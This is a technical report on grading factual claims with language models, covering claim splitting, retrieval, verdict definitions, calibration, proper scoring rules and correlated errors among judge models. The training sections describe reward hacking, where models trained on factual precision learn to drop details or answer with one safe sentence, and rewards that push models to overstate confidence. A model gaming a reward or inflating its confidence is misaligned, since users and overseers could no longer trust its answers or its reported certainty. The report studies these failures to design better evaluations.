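# Grading factual claims with language models: separate judges, verdict categories and confidence scores

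## How a language model grades a factual claim

A language model can write a long answer in which most statements are true and a few are false. Claim-level grading is a method for telling them apart. A program splits the answer into claims that can each be checked separately, and a language model grades each claim. The grader can be the writer model, which produced the answer, or a judge, which is a separate model call that usually includes retrieved documents. The grade can be a verdict, which is a label from a short fixed list (in this report, supported, unverifiable or refuted), or a confidence score, which is a number on a fine scale.

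The method grew out of work on the cost of checking claims by hand. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per text to compare short machine-written biographies with Wikipedia, and found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. They then automated the procedure with a retriever and a judging model. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google searches to cover other topics. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept the web search but graded only claims that a reliable outside source could in principle settle. Later work still builds on these three. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) follows FActScore's steps but uses VeriScore's prompt for splitting text into claims, and *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the steps of splitting, searching and verifying but trains a single model to do them all.

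### From an answer to a total

In the notation of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a sentence S becomes a set of claims c₁ to cₙ. A retrieval module finds evidence snippets Eᵢ for each claim cᵢ, and a verifier gives the claim a label yᵢ based on that evidence. A last step combines the labels into one judgement on the answer.

Splitting turns an answer into a list of claims. For example, an invented answer might read, "The Wexcombe Bridge is a graceful steel arch. It opened in 1932 and carries two lanes of traffic." One claim on the list would be that the bridge opened in 1932. Each claim has to be smaller than a sentence because a sentence can mix true and false information. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in an average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces.

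Each extracted claim must also make sense on its own. "It opened in 1932" is useless as a search query because it doesn't identify what opened. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) therefore has a model split each sentence, replace pronouns and incomplete names, restore missing relations of time and cause, add presupposed context, and check that the result is concrete enough to verify. The resulting claim is "The Wexcombe Bridge opened in 1932". No document could settle the word "graceful". FActScore and SAFE still extract such material, which can then lower the writer model's total score, while VeriScore drops opinions, advice and hypotheticals at this point.

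Splitting a claim can also distort its meaning or introduce errors. In an example from Song and colleagues, a sentence about Andrew Johnson's impeachment and the precedent it set loses its meaning when cut into short facts. *TriQua* (2026) reports that, for short claims supplied with evidence, a judge that grades the claim whole gets the best overall results. This is consistent with earlier findings that mistakes in splitting carry over into the verdict.

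The retrieval step takes one claim and returns a few passages. FActScore draws them from Wikipedia. SAFE has a model write search queries in several rounds, while VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the verifier first rates its confidence on a group of related claims. If the rating is "high", it gives a verdict without searching, and any lower rating triggers a search. The system needs about 80% fewer searches than the rival system that uses the fewest.

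The share of claims graded as supported depends a good deal on the collection used. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, graded the same biographies against web results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that answered at length, the share was about twenty percentage points lower with Wikipedia, a larger difference than any between the training methods they compared. Min and colleagues had included this dependence in their definition, which treats a claim as supported by a given source rather than as true.

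The grading step takes a claim and its packet and returns a verdict. In FActScore, the prompt ends with "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities that the judging model assigns to those two words. If the model's owner does not expose the probabilities, the program looks for either word in the reply. The correct verdict depends on the evidence and on how the system defines each verdict. The table compares the definitions used by VeriScore, FActScore and ProClaim, a system for checking scientific claims from *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026).

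| Evidence on "the bridge opened in 1932" | VeriScore | FActScore | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source confirms 1932 | supported | supported | support |
| The search finds nothing | inconclusive | not supported | refute, if the search was thorough |
| A source gives 1934 | contradicted | not supported | refute |
| One source gives 1932, another 1934 | inconclusive | ruled out by assumption | uncertain |

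VeriScore's "inconclusive" corresponds to unverifiable and its "contradicted" to refuted; some other schemes have a separate verdict for disagreement between sources. The definitions differ most in the second row, which is a common case. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, 176 were supported and only 9 contradicted, while for 128 the results left at least part of the claim unsettled. ProClaim's rule makes some sense for matters of scientific consensus, which a thorough search should find, but it would count many true claims about obscure facts, such as the opening dates of minor bridges, as errors.

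Each step works on the output of the one before, so a wrong grade does not show where the mistake happened. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced one such case, a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search had found the sentence that refutes it. The judge's written reasoning concluded "refuted", but its verdict field contained "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule in the surrounding code changed it to "not enough information". This kind of error recurred in tests with small evidence stores, where searching was easy. With their simplest search procedure, 34 claims were marked as lacking evidence although the benchmark had a definite answer, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

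The last step combines all the verdicts into one number. The simplest such score is factual precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the total number of claims T. An answer with ten claims, seven of them supported, has a precision of 0.7. Every claim has equal weight, so under FActScore a date that nobody can confirm lowers the score as much as a date that a source contradicts. Precision also doesn't measure how much the answer covers, so an answer that consists of one correct claim has a precision of 1.

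SAFE introduced a measure called F1@K to deal with this, and VeriScore adopted it. It sets a target of K supported claims, defines recall as R = min(S/K, 1), and takes the harmonic mean of precision P and recall:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

With K = 20, the ten-claim answer has a recall of 0.35 and an F1@20 of about 0.47, and the one-claim answer's F1@20 drops to about 0.10. The correction also changes how real models rank. *HalluLens* (2025) recounts results from SAFE's own benchmark in which Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. However, the choice of K makes the scores partly arbitrary. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims across the models under test, and Amatya and colleagues found that using a different pool of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

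### Three things that a "score" can mean

A score for a single claim is harder to interpret than a total because it can mean at least three things. It may be the probability that the claim is true, or the judge's confidence in its verdict, which is the probability that the label is right for the evidence. It may also be a measure of severity, or how bad any error is, which is not a probability.

A judge's confidence in its verdict can differ widely from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932 (the figures in this example are invented). If the search returns ten passages about other bridges, the judge can be 95% confident in "unverifiable", because the passages neither support nor contradict the claim. The probability that the claim is true may still be 0.7 if the writer model usually gets such dates right. If a reliable county record gives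 1934, the judge may again be 95% confident, this time in "refuted", and the probability that the claim is true falls to about 0.05. If two equally good sources give 1932 and 1934, that probability is near one half, and the judge can be almost certain that the sources disagree.

The verdict, the confidence score and the probability of truth don't measure how much harm an error could do. A date that is wrong by two years does little harm in a travel guide, while a false claim that the bridge can bear a forty-tonne lorry could get someone killed. A judge might still refute both claims on equally good evidence, with the same confidence and the same probability of truth.

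Published systems produce different kinds of scores. *FactReasoner* (2025) computes the probability that a claim is true given the retrieved texts, including texts that contradict each other. Pavlíček and colleagues use a judge that gives its confidence in its reading of whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. Their code accepts a decisive verdict only if at least one passage that matches the verdict has a confidence of 0.6 or more. The test for calibration depends on what the score measures. If it is the probability that a claim is true, about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 should turn out to be true. If it is confidence in a verdict, one would count correct verdicts instead. Severity scores can't be tested this way because there is no frequency to compare them with.

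### Who grades, and in what form

Grading methods differ in whether the writer model or a separate judge grades the claim, and in whether the grade is a verdict or a number. All four combinations exist. Self-RAG, as Pavlíček and colleagues describe it, trains the writer model to emit special markers that critique its own output, which is something like a verdict. In *LoVeC* (2025), the writer model rates its confidence in each of its own sentences from 0 to 10 and should give low scores to anything it has made up. VeriScore prompts a separate judge model for a label. FactReasoner also separates grading from writing, but it calculates a number from a probabilistic model of the relations between claims and retrieved texts. *FactCorrector* (2026) explicitly contrasts this approach with VeriScore's prompting.

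| | Verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Writer model | Self-RAG: markers that critique the model's own output | LoVeC: 0 to 10 for each of its own sentences |
| Separate judge | VeriScore: a label based on search results | FactReasoner: a probability based on retrieved texts |

People often compare diagonally opposite cells in this table. Suppose a team replaces a writer model's 0-to-10 scores with a separate judge's verdicts and catches more wrong dates. The judge may have done better because it did not produce the claims, or because three labels are easier to apply consistently than eleven numbers. If only the judge could search the web, that could also explain the improvement. A team that can make only one of these changes can't tell from this result which one to make.

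The remedy is to change one property at a time. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges of different sizes identical evidence for 300 claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the correct verdict for 186 of them, while a model three times its size from the same developer's series got only 156. The bigger models abstained much more, and the verdicts they gave were right no more often than the small judge's. If the larger judge had also had a better search engine, its weakness might well have gone unnoticed. Amatya and colleagues examined five published methods for making models more factual, each of which had its own base model, training data, test questions, judge and metric. When they tested all five under the same conditions, none showed a substantial gain over the untrained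 model.

### Measuring a model and training it

The grades are used to build training data and to evaluate finished models, and *Stick to What You Know* uses one pipeline for both.

A measurement can be useful despite some flaws. Some errors cancel out, since a judge that wrongly accepts one claim and wrongly rejects another still gets the total right. The best of Min and colleagues' automatic estimators came within two percentage points of the human totals for ChatGPT and InstructGPT, although they concede that it is imperfect on individual claims. Other flaws are known and can be disclosed. Precision favors a model that states little or often declines to answer, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting it with the refusal rate and the average number of claims.

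Training removes these protections. In reinforcement learning, the writer model produces many answers, a program converts the grades into a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. If the reward is factual precision, and a true opening date that no web page mentions counts the same as a false one, the model can raise its reward by leaving out the date or by answering with one safe sentence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports it in answers that became less detailed or strayed from the question. The judge's own mistakes can also matter more in training. If a judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the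 measurement error is small while such claims are rare, but training can make them common by rewarding them.

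## The writer's own confidence or a separate judge

Grading with the model that wrote the answer takes the fewest resources, because that model is already running and needs no search engine. A developer can prompt it to give a confidence score after each claim. A program can also calculate a score from the probabilities the model gave to the words of the claim, or from how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question several times.

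All these numbers come from the same weights (the parameters fixed in training) that produced the claim. Suppose the Wexcombe Bridge opened in 1934, but the training text gave 1932 often enough for the model to learn the wrong year. The same training that led the model to write 1932 will also lead it to rate 1932 as correct, and ten more answers will probably all give 1932. If the model had learned nothing about the bridge and guessed, the extra answers would scatter over several years, and the disagreement would expose the guess. The writer's confidence can therefore reveal guesses, but it is poor at revealing errors that the model has learned firmly. A separate judge that reads the county record can catch both, because the record doesn't depend on the writer's training.

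### How much the writer's confidence reveals

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared two ways of scoring claims from five writer models. Each model wrote 500 biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, then answered every prompt ten more times. A small language model estimated how strongly each extra answer implied a claim, and the average over the ten answers was the claim's score. The researchers also collected a stated confidence for each claim. A judge with the matching Wikipedia article decided which claims were correct.

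The table reports AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ECE groups claims by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and the share of its claims that are true, so lower is better.

| Writer model (biographies) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, repeated answers | ECE, stated | ECE, repeated answers |
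|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

A model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is correct, but comparing repeated answers gives a considerably better one. The gap was smaller on the science and geography questions, where stated confidence scored 0.58 to 0.65 and the best measures based on repeated answers scored 0.67 to 0.72. Using more elaborate comparisons or more than five extra answers improved the results little.

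GPT-4o's row shows why one measure isn't enough. Its stated confidence has the lowest calibration error of the five but nearly the worst AUROC. About 79% of its claims were correct, so a model with that accuracy could be perfectly calibrated by giving every claim a confidence of 0.79, but those scores wouldn't help a reader decide which claims to doubt. Deleting doubtful claims requires scores that separate true claims from false ones. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

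### The incentive to overstate

Training could improve a model's stated confidence, but a model that gets more reward for sounding sure will learn to sound sure. Let c be the stated confidence, y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and p be the probability that it is true. If the reward is c × y, the expected reward is cp. This grows with c whenever p is above zero, so the best report is always 1. With p = 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.36, while a report of 1 gets 0.6. Reporting 1 maximizes the expected reward even for a claim that has a 5% chance of being true.

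The objection fails for a reward that charges for misplaced confidence. The Brier score is one such reward, −(c − y)². Three lines show where its expected value is highest:

1. E = −p(c − 1)² − (1 − p)c²
2. dE/dc = −2p(c − 1) − 2(1 − p)c = 2(p − c)
3. The slope is positive while c < p and negative once c > p, so E is highest at c = p.

With p = 0.6, the honest report now scores −0.24 on average and a report of 1 scores −0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reports get the highest average score.

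If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get the highest possible reward by writing something false and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. The reward becomes y − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the reported confidence. An answer with probability p of being correct, reported with confidence p, then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be true and reporting that probability. Some other proper scoring rules don't work here. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on the penalty for a confident error. With that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with confidence 0.5, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a certain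 falsehood reported with confidence 0. Damani and colleagues prove their result for scoring rules with bounded penalties.

They tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. After training for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% of answers right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer. With the Brier term, calibration error fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%. On six datasets outside the training material, calibration error was 0.21 with the term and 0.46 without it. The objection therefore applies to naive rewards but not to self-reported confidence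 in general, although calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others.

### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A short HotpotQA answer needs only one confidence score, but a biography may need thirty. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that the Brier term works much less well for these longer answers. The paper's writer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reasons about the question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When Liu and Wang rewarded correctness and the Brier score together, summed over all claims, about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. AUROC on FactBench, a set of questions from real users, went from 0.605 to no more than 0.621.

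This doesn't contradict the derivation, which shows which report is best but not how strongly training pulls towards it. The expected loss from a wrong report is only (c − p)². Reporting 0.95 for a claim with a probability of 0.84 lowers the expected reward by about 0.012, whereas replacing a false claim with a true one at that confidence raises the reward by about 1.9 under Liu and Wang's scheme. They give a similar explanation, that the training algorithm compares whole answers containing different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect how many claims are right. As training makes more of the claims true, reporting high confidence for all of them also earns a higher expected reward.

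They therefore trained confidence first and factuality afterwards. VeriScore, the search-based judge described earlier, graded the claims in an answer. Another model then rewrote the stated confidences and the reasoning behind them, aiming for values above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The writer model learned to prefer the corrected version to the original. Both versions contained the same claims, so it could learn only from the difference in confidence. In the last stage, Liu and Wang rewarded true claims but excluded the words and numbers that express confidence from the update, so that the model couldn't unlearn its calibration.

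On FactBench, AUROC rose to 0.648 after the confidence stage and to 0.667 at the end. The share of supported claims reached 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for Chen and colleagues' method, which rewards factuality without modelling confidence. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676 and calibration error grew from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good calibration on biographies to its uniformly low confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because uniform scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The accuracy gains also warrant some caution because VeriScore both supplied the training labels and measured the results.

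*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains the writer model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, with no numerical score, and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. Each step's training label depends on the share of its claims that VeriScore rated as supported. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the biography score (VeriScore's F1, on a scale of 100) rose from 43.5 to 54.7. Training on the cleaned-up answers without the marks raised it to 48.1, so more than half of the gain depended on the marks.

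In both methods, a separate judge with search results teaches the writer model when to be confident, and the writer then works without the judge. The derivation makes c match the probability that y is 1, but the judge sets y, so the writer's confidence depends on how the judge defines its verdicts. The writer therefore partly learns to predict what a search engine will find. Suppose the claim about the bridge has a 0.7 chance of being true, but a search would confirm only half of such true claims. If the judge counts unconfirmed claims as 0, the best confidence to report is 0.35. Liu and Wang's target of 0.5 for inconclusive claims has a related problem, because a failed search doesn't make a claim as likely to be false as true.

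### How independent a separate judge is

A separate judge often makes the same mistakes as the writer, even when it is a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, made by the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated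 link between them.

Some of the models then served as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and understated that of stronger ones. Shared errors are enough to produce this apparent favouritism towards related models, even if no judge recognises or prefers its own style.

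Adding judges helps less than the head count suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses and measured the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always err together. The effective number of judges in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The study's main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their error correlation (ρ) was 0.206, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three together carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies brought no visible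 benefit, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own models.

The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but a mixed panel of eleven was right in 91.5% of cases by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Adding independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough. The effective number is best read as a warning against making too much of agreement, and Hossain and colleagues say it doesn't predict a panel's accuracy.

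Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, grade against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even with each vendor's higher tier. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This could be because the judges shared training, because they all read the criteria too literally, or because the human raters who supplied the correct grades disagreed with one another.

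Neither experiment tested claims against retrieved documents. Evidence could reduce the correlation by giving all judges the same correct passage, or raise it by giving them all the same misleading one. The closest test comes from Bouchard and colleagues, whose main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of their writer models. They had GPT-4o regrade a sample of 400 claims from each writer model, half of which Gemini had marked correct. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement), was 0.84 on both Gemini's own claims and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o marked 48.8% of Gemini's claims correct and 48.0% of its own. If either judge favoured its own text, the figures for the two models' claims should have differed. No human graded the samples, so the check can't detect errors that both judges make, but it suggests that self-preference shrinks when a judge has a relevant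 article to read.

### The gain from evidence and the gain from a second model

A separate judge usually differs from the writer model both in its weights and in what it can read. Three experiments help separate the effects of these differences, although none varies both on the same claims.

Damani and colleagues trained a second model, the same size as the writer and given no additional evidence, only to predict whether the writer's answers were correct. On HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.69 for the writer that had learned to state its own confidence. On other datasets the writer scored 0.68 and the second model 0.58, or 0.60 for a version trained on the Brier score. One explanation they offer is that a model rating its own answer can use the internal representations that produced it. Using the same weights to write and to judge makes firmly learned errors harder to detect,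 but it may also help the writer detect when it is guessing. Since the second model started from the same base as the writer, the experiment doesn't rule out that a model from another family would have done better.

Luo and colleagues kept the model the same and added evidence, but gave it to the writer rather than to a judge. Retrieved documents raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 39.9 to 84.4 on biographies, where the model had learned less, but only from 71.2 to 73.2 on FAVA, another benchmark of long answers. The model did as well on FAVA without documents (73.4) once it had learned to mark its own reasoning.

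Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, came closest to a direct comparison. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write biographies, using different graders to choose the preferred drafts, and then measured the share of correct facts.

| Grader used to rank the drafts | Correct facts in the trained model's biographies |
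|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 51.0% |
| Writer model trained to grade from memory | 56.8% |
| Writer model with retrieved text | 58.5% |
| FenCE, a judge trained for checking, with three search tools | 60.9% |

Evidence added 1.7 points and the trained judge, FenCE, added another 2.4, though some of that second gain may come from its better search tools. With 100 test prompts, both gains could partly be noise. FenCE began as the same Llama model that wrote the biographies, and Xie and colleagues trained it on claims that people had compared with documents. On a benchmark that gives every judge the same documents, this training raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) from 66.4% to 74.7%. The untrained Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size, reached 72.6%.

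A team that wants better grades should improve retrieval first, and then the judge's ability to compare claims with documents. Using a judge from another company seems to matter less. A second model with neither documents nor special training will often repeat the writer's mistakes, and its agreement can make them look confirmed.

### Where the writer's confidence is the only option

Some claims have no evidence that a program can retrieve. The opening date of a minor bridge may exist only in a paper archive, and an assistant on a private network may have no search engine. Even a web search left many of the claims in Song and colleagues' test at least partly unsettled. A judge can correctly call all these claims unverifiable, but that doesn't help a reader decide which to rely on. The reader can still rank them by the writer's confidence.

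Separate checks also take time. A judge has to wait for the claim, search for evidence and read it, and comparing repeated answers requires generating about five extra ones. Only the model writing the answer can provide a warning beside each claim as it appears. Liu and Wang's system drops claims below a chosen confidence and prints the confidence score beside each of the rest. Luo and colleagues' version also takes a single pass, and it cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average writing time from 58 to 37 seconds because the answers became shorter.

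The writer's own report can be useful even when a judge with documents is available, because the documents contain no information about what the writer knows. When FenCE found an error in a draft, Xie and colleagues asked the writer model, without documents, whether the claim was factual. If the model answered "unknown", they deleted the claim instead of correcting it, since teaching a model to state facts it barely knows can encourage it to guess. This raised the share of correct facts from 64.4% to 65.4%.

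Without evidence to check the claims at hand, a developer has to choose the confidence cut-off using other claims that can be checked. Bouchard and colleagues found that this works tolerably for scores based on repeated answers. As long as the scoring method stayed the same, a cut-off chosen on biographies did almost as well on science and geography as one chosen on those subjects, and vice versa. But they had picked science and geography topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. Claims that no search can settle are likely to concern much more obscure things, and Damani and colleagues' trained model was already far less well calibrated outside its training material. The writer's confidence is therefore likely to be less accurate on such claims than the tests suggest.

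## How a judge produces a continuous score and how stable it is

A developer can get a continuous score from a judge that gives verdicts by asking it to write a number, reading the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, or running it several times and counting the answers. These methods measure different things, so they can produce very different scores for the same claim.

### Three ways to get a number

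Asking for a written number works with any model that returns text, and adds only a few words to each reply. The prompt sets the scale and defines the number, for example as confidence from 0 to 100 that the evidence supports the claim. However, the model generates "85" the same way it generates any other word, without having to calculate it from anything.

The second method uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns the probabilities at the position of the verdict into a score. If q(v) is the probability of token v, and the sets Y and N contain the tokens that express "yes" and "no", the score is

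p(yes) = Σ q(v) over Y / [Σ q(v) over Y + Σ q(v) over N].

Each answer needs a set of tokens because "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.04 to "yes", 0.34 to "No", 0.02 to "no" and the remaining 0.10 to tokens that mean neither. The score is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60, which is the probability that this judge, with this prompt, answers yes rather than no. If the program keeps only the verdict, it reduces this score to a yes or no.

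Reading the probabilities takes no extra calls, but the model's provider has to expose them. The commercial service examined in *Auditing the Judge* shows them for only the 20 most likely tokens. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models showed none as of March 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models hide them while reasoning is switched on.

If the judge grades on a scale, the program can multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results to get a weighted average. Suppose the most likely score for each of two claims is 5, with a probability of 0.6. The average is 4.6 if the remaining probability is on 4, but 3.4 if it is on 1. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends this average because the most likely score hides such differences. In tests for *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average consistently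 did better than the most likely score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that it usually did.

The third method, repeated sampling, needs only text output and a setting that lets answers vary between runs. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) ran each judge three times on every claim and computed the share of runs that gave each verdict. With three runs, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. More runs give a finer and more reliable number, but n runs cost about n times as much as one. The standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the long-run frequency of the verdict. For a judge that would answer yes 60% of the time, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred.

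### One claim with three different scores

Suppose a judge must decide whether the evidence supports the claim that the Wexcombe Bridge opened in 1932. The search found one passage, which says workers completed the bridge in 1932. The judge writes a short analysis before answering yes or no. The figures below are invented.

| Method | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | The judge adds "confidence: 85" to its answer | 0.85 |
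| Token probabilities | The analysis concludes that the bridge opened on completion, after which "yes" has a probability of 0.998 and "no" 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Ten runs | Six analyses treat completion as opening, and four point out that a finished bridge can open later | 0.60 |

The last two scores differ because the judge's answer depends on its analysis. If r stands for an analysis the judge might write, then

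P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r), summed over all possible analyses.

The token probabilities give P(yes | r), where r is the one analysis the judge wrote. Repeated runs estimate P(yes), which also reflects how often the judge would write a different analysis. A score that the judge writes out, such as 0.85, may differ from both.

The share of 0.60 measures only how often this judge accepts this passage as support. Neither it nor any of the other scores is the probability that the claim is true.

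Research hasn't settled how best to measure a model's confidence in its own answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which written confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples beat written confidence. It also shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare the methods, even when the answers are the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its written confidence is not, or the reverse, so a test of one method is weak evidence about the others.

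### Saturated probabilities and the judge's reasoning

Token probabilities like the 0.999 in the example are common, a pattern known as saturation. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare claims and summaries with source documents and return an analysis and a verdict in a structured format. On three public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of the verdicts had a token probability above 0.999. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims with Wikipedia passages, 95% of the wrong verdicts also had a probability above 0.999.

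*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces saturation to the order in which a judge writes. The judge had to fill in a reasoning field before the verdict field, so its reasoning had already determined the verdict. The token probability then mostly measures how reliably the judge copies its conclusion. Tests for *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that written reasoning concentrated the probabilities, and that leaving it out often improved the scores.

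It doesn't always work, though. *Cherry-pick Override* also tried asking for a single letter as the verdict, but the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text. Each of the other verdicts had a probability below one in 20 billion.

Saturated probabilities can still be useful for ranking, since 0.9999 is higher than 0.9991. Qi and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the token probabilities separated correct verdicts from wrong ones. On internal tests at Indeed, the job site where they work, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995, depending on what the judge was checking, but on the public benchmarks it was no better than about 0.5.

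Their alternative, VERDI, estimates confidence from the judge's written analysis. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, check each one against the source and then combine the results into a verdict. A program then computes three main measures:

- the share of reasoning steps whose conclusion agrees with the final verdict;
- the share of claims that fall on the majority side, so 0.5 is an even split;
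- the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

In the bridge example, the judge might conclude in one step that the passage supports 1932 and in another that no passage gives an opening date. If the verdict is "yes", only half of the steps support it, which suggests the verdict is doubtful even though its token probability is 0.999. The second measure is less useful for isolated claims, because it always equals 1 if the judge has just one claim and doesn't divide it.

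VERDI also counts the words, hedges such as "partially", negations and quotations in the analysis. A logistic regression, fitted to cases with known answers, combines all seven measures into a confidence score. This takes no additional calls to the judge. The table compares VERDI's AUROC with that of two other methods, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Benchmark | Token probability | Agreement among five samples | VERDI |
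|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries against news articles) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| FEVER (claims against Wikipedia) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| SciFact (claims against biomedical abstracts) | 0.51 | not tested | 0.91 |

VERDI's gain on SummEval is smaller than it looks. Qi and colleagues tested the sampling method on only 500 summaries, and on those same summaries VERDI scored 0.67, barely ahead. The token probabilities' AUROC of 0.37 is also informative, because it means that wrong verdicts tended to have the higher probabilities. VERDI's regression learned from labelled cases whether a high value of each measure suggests a right or a wrong verdict. With the same labelled cases, a program could have reversed the token probabilities and reached 0.63. For Qwen3.5-27B, one of the other judges, the reversed probabilities would have scored 0.675 on SummEval, above VERDI's 0.637. The gains on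 FEVER and SciFact are more convincing, because token probabilities scored near 0.5 there and reversing them would have made little difference.

In Indeed's tests, VERDI was much better than written confidence at finding errors in claims attributed to job seekers (0.83 against 0.63). It did worse than written confidence on exaggerated promises (0.46 against 0.74), where the judge has less evidence to quote. On three kinds of check with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, VERDI flagged 17–23% of the verdicts for human review, and these contained 71–88% of the errors.

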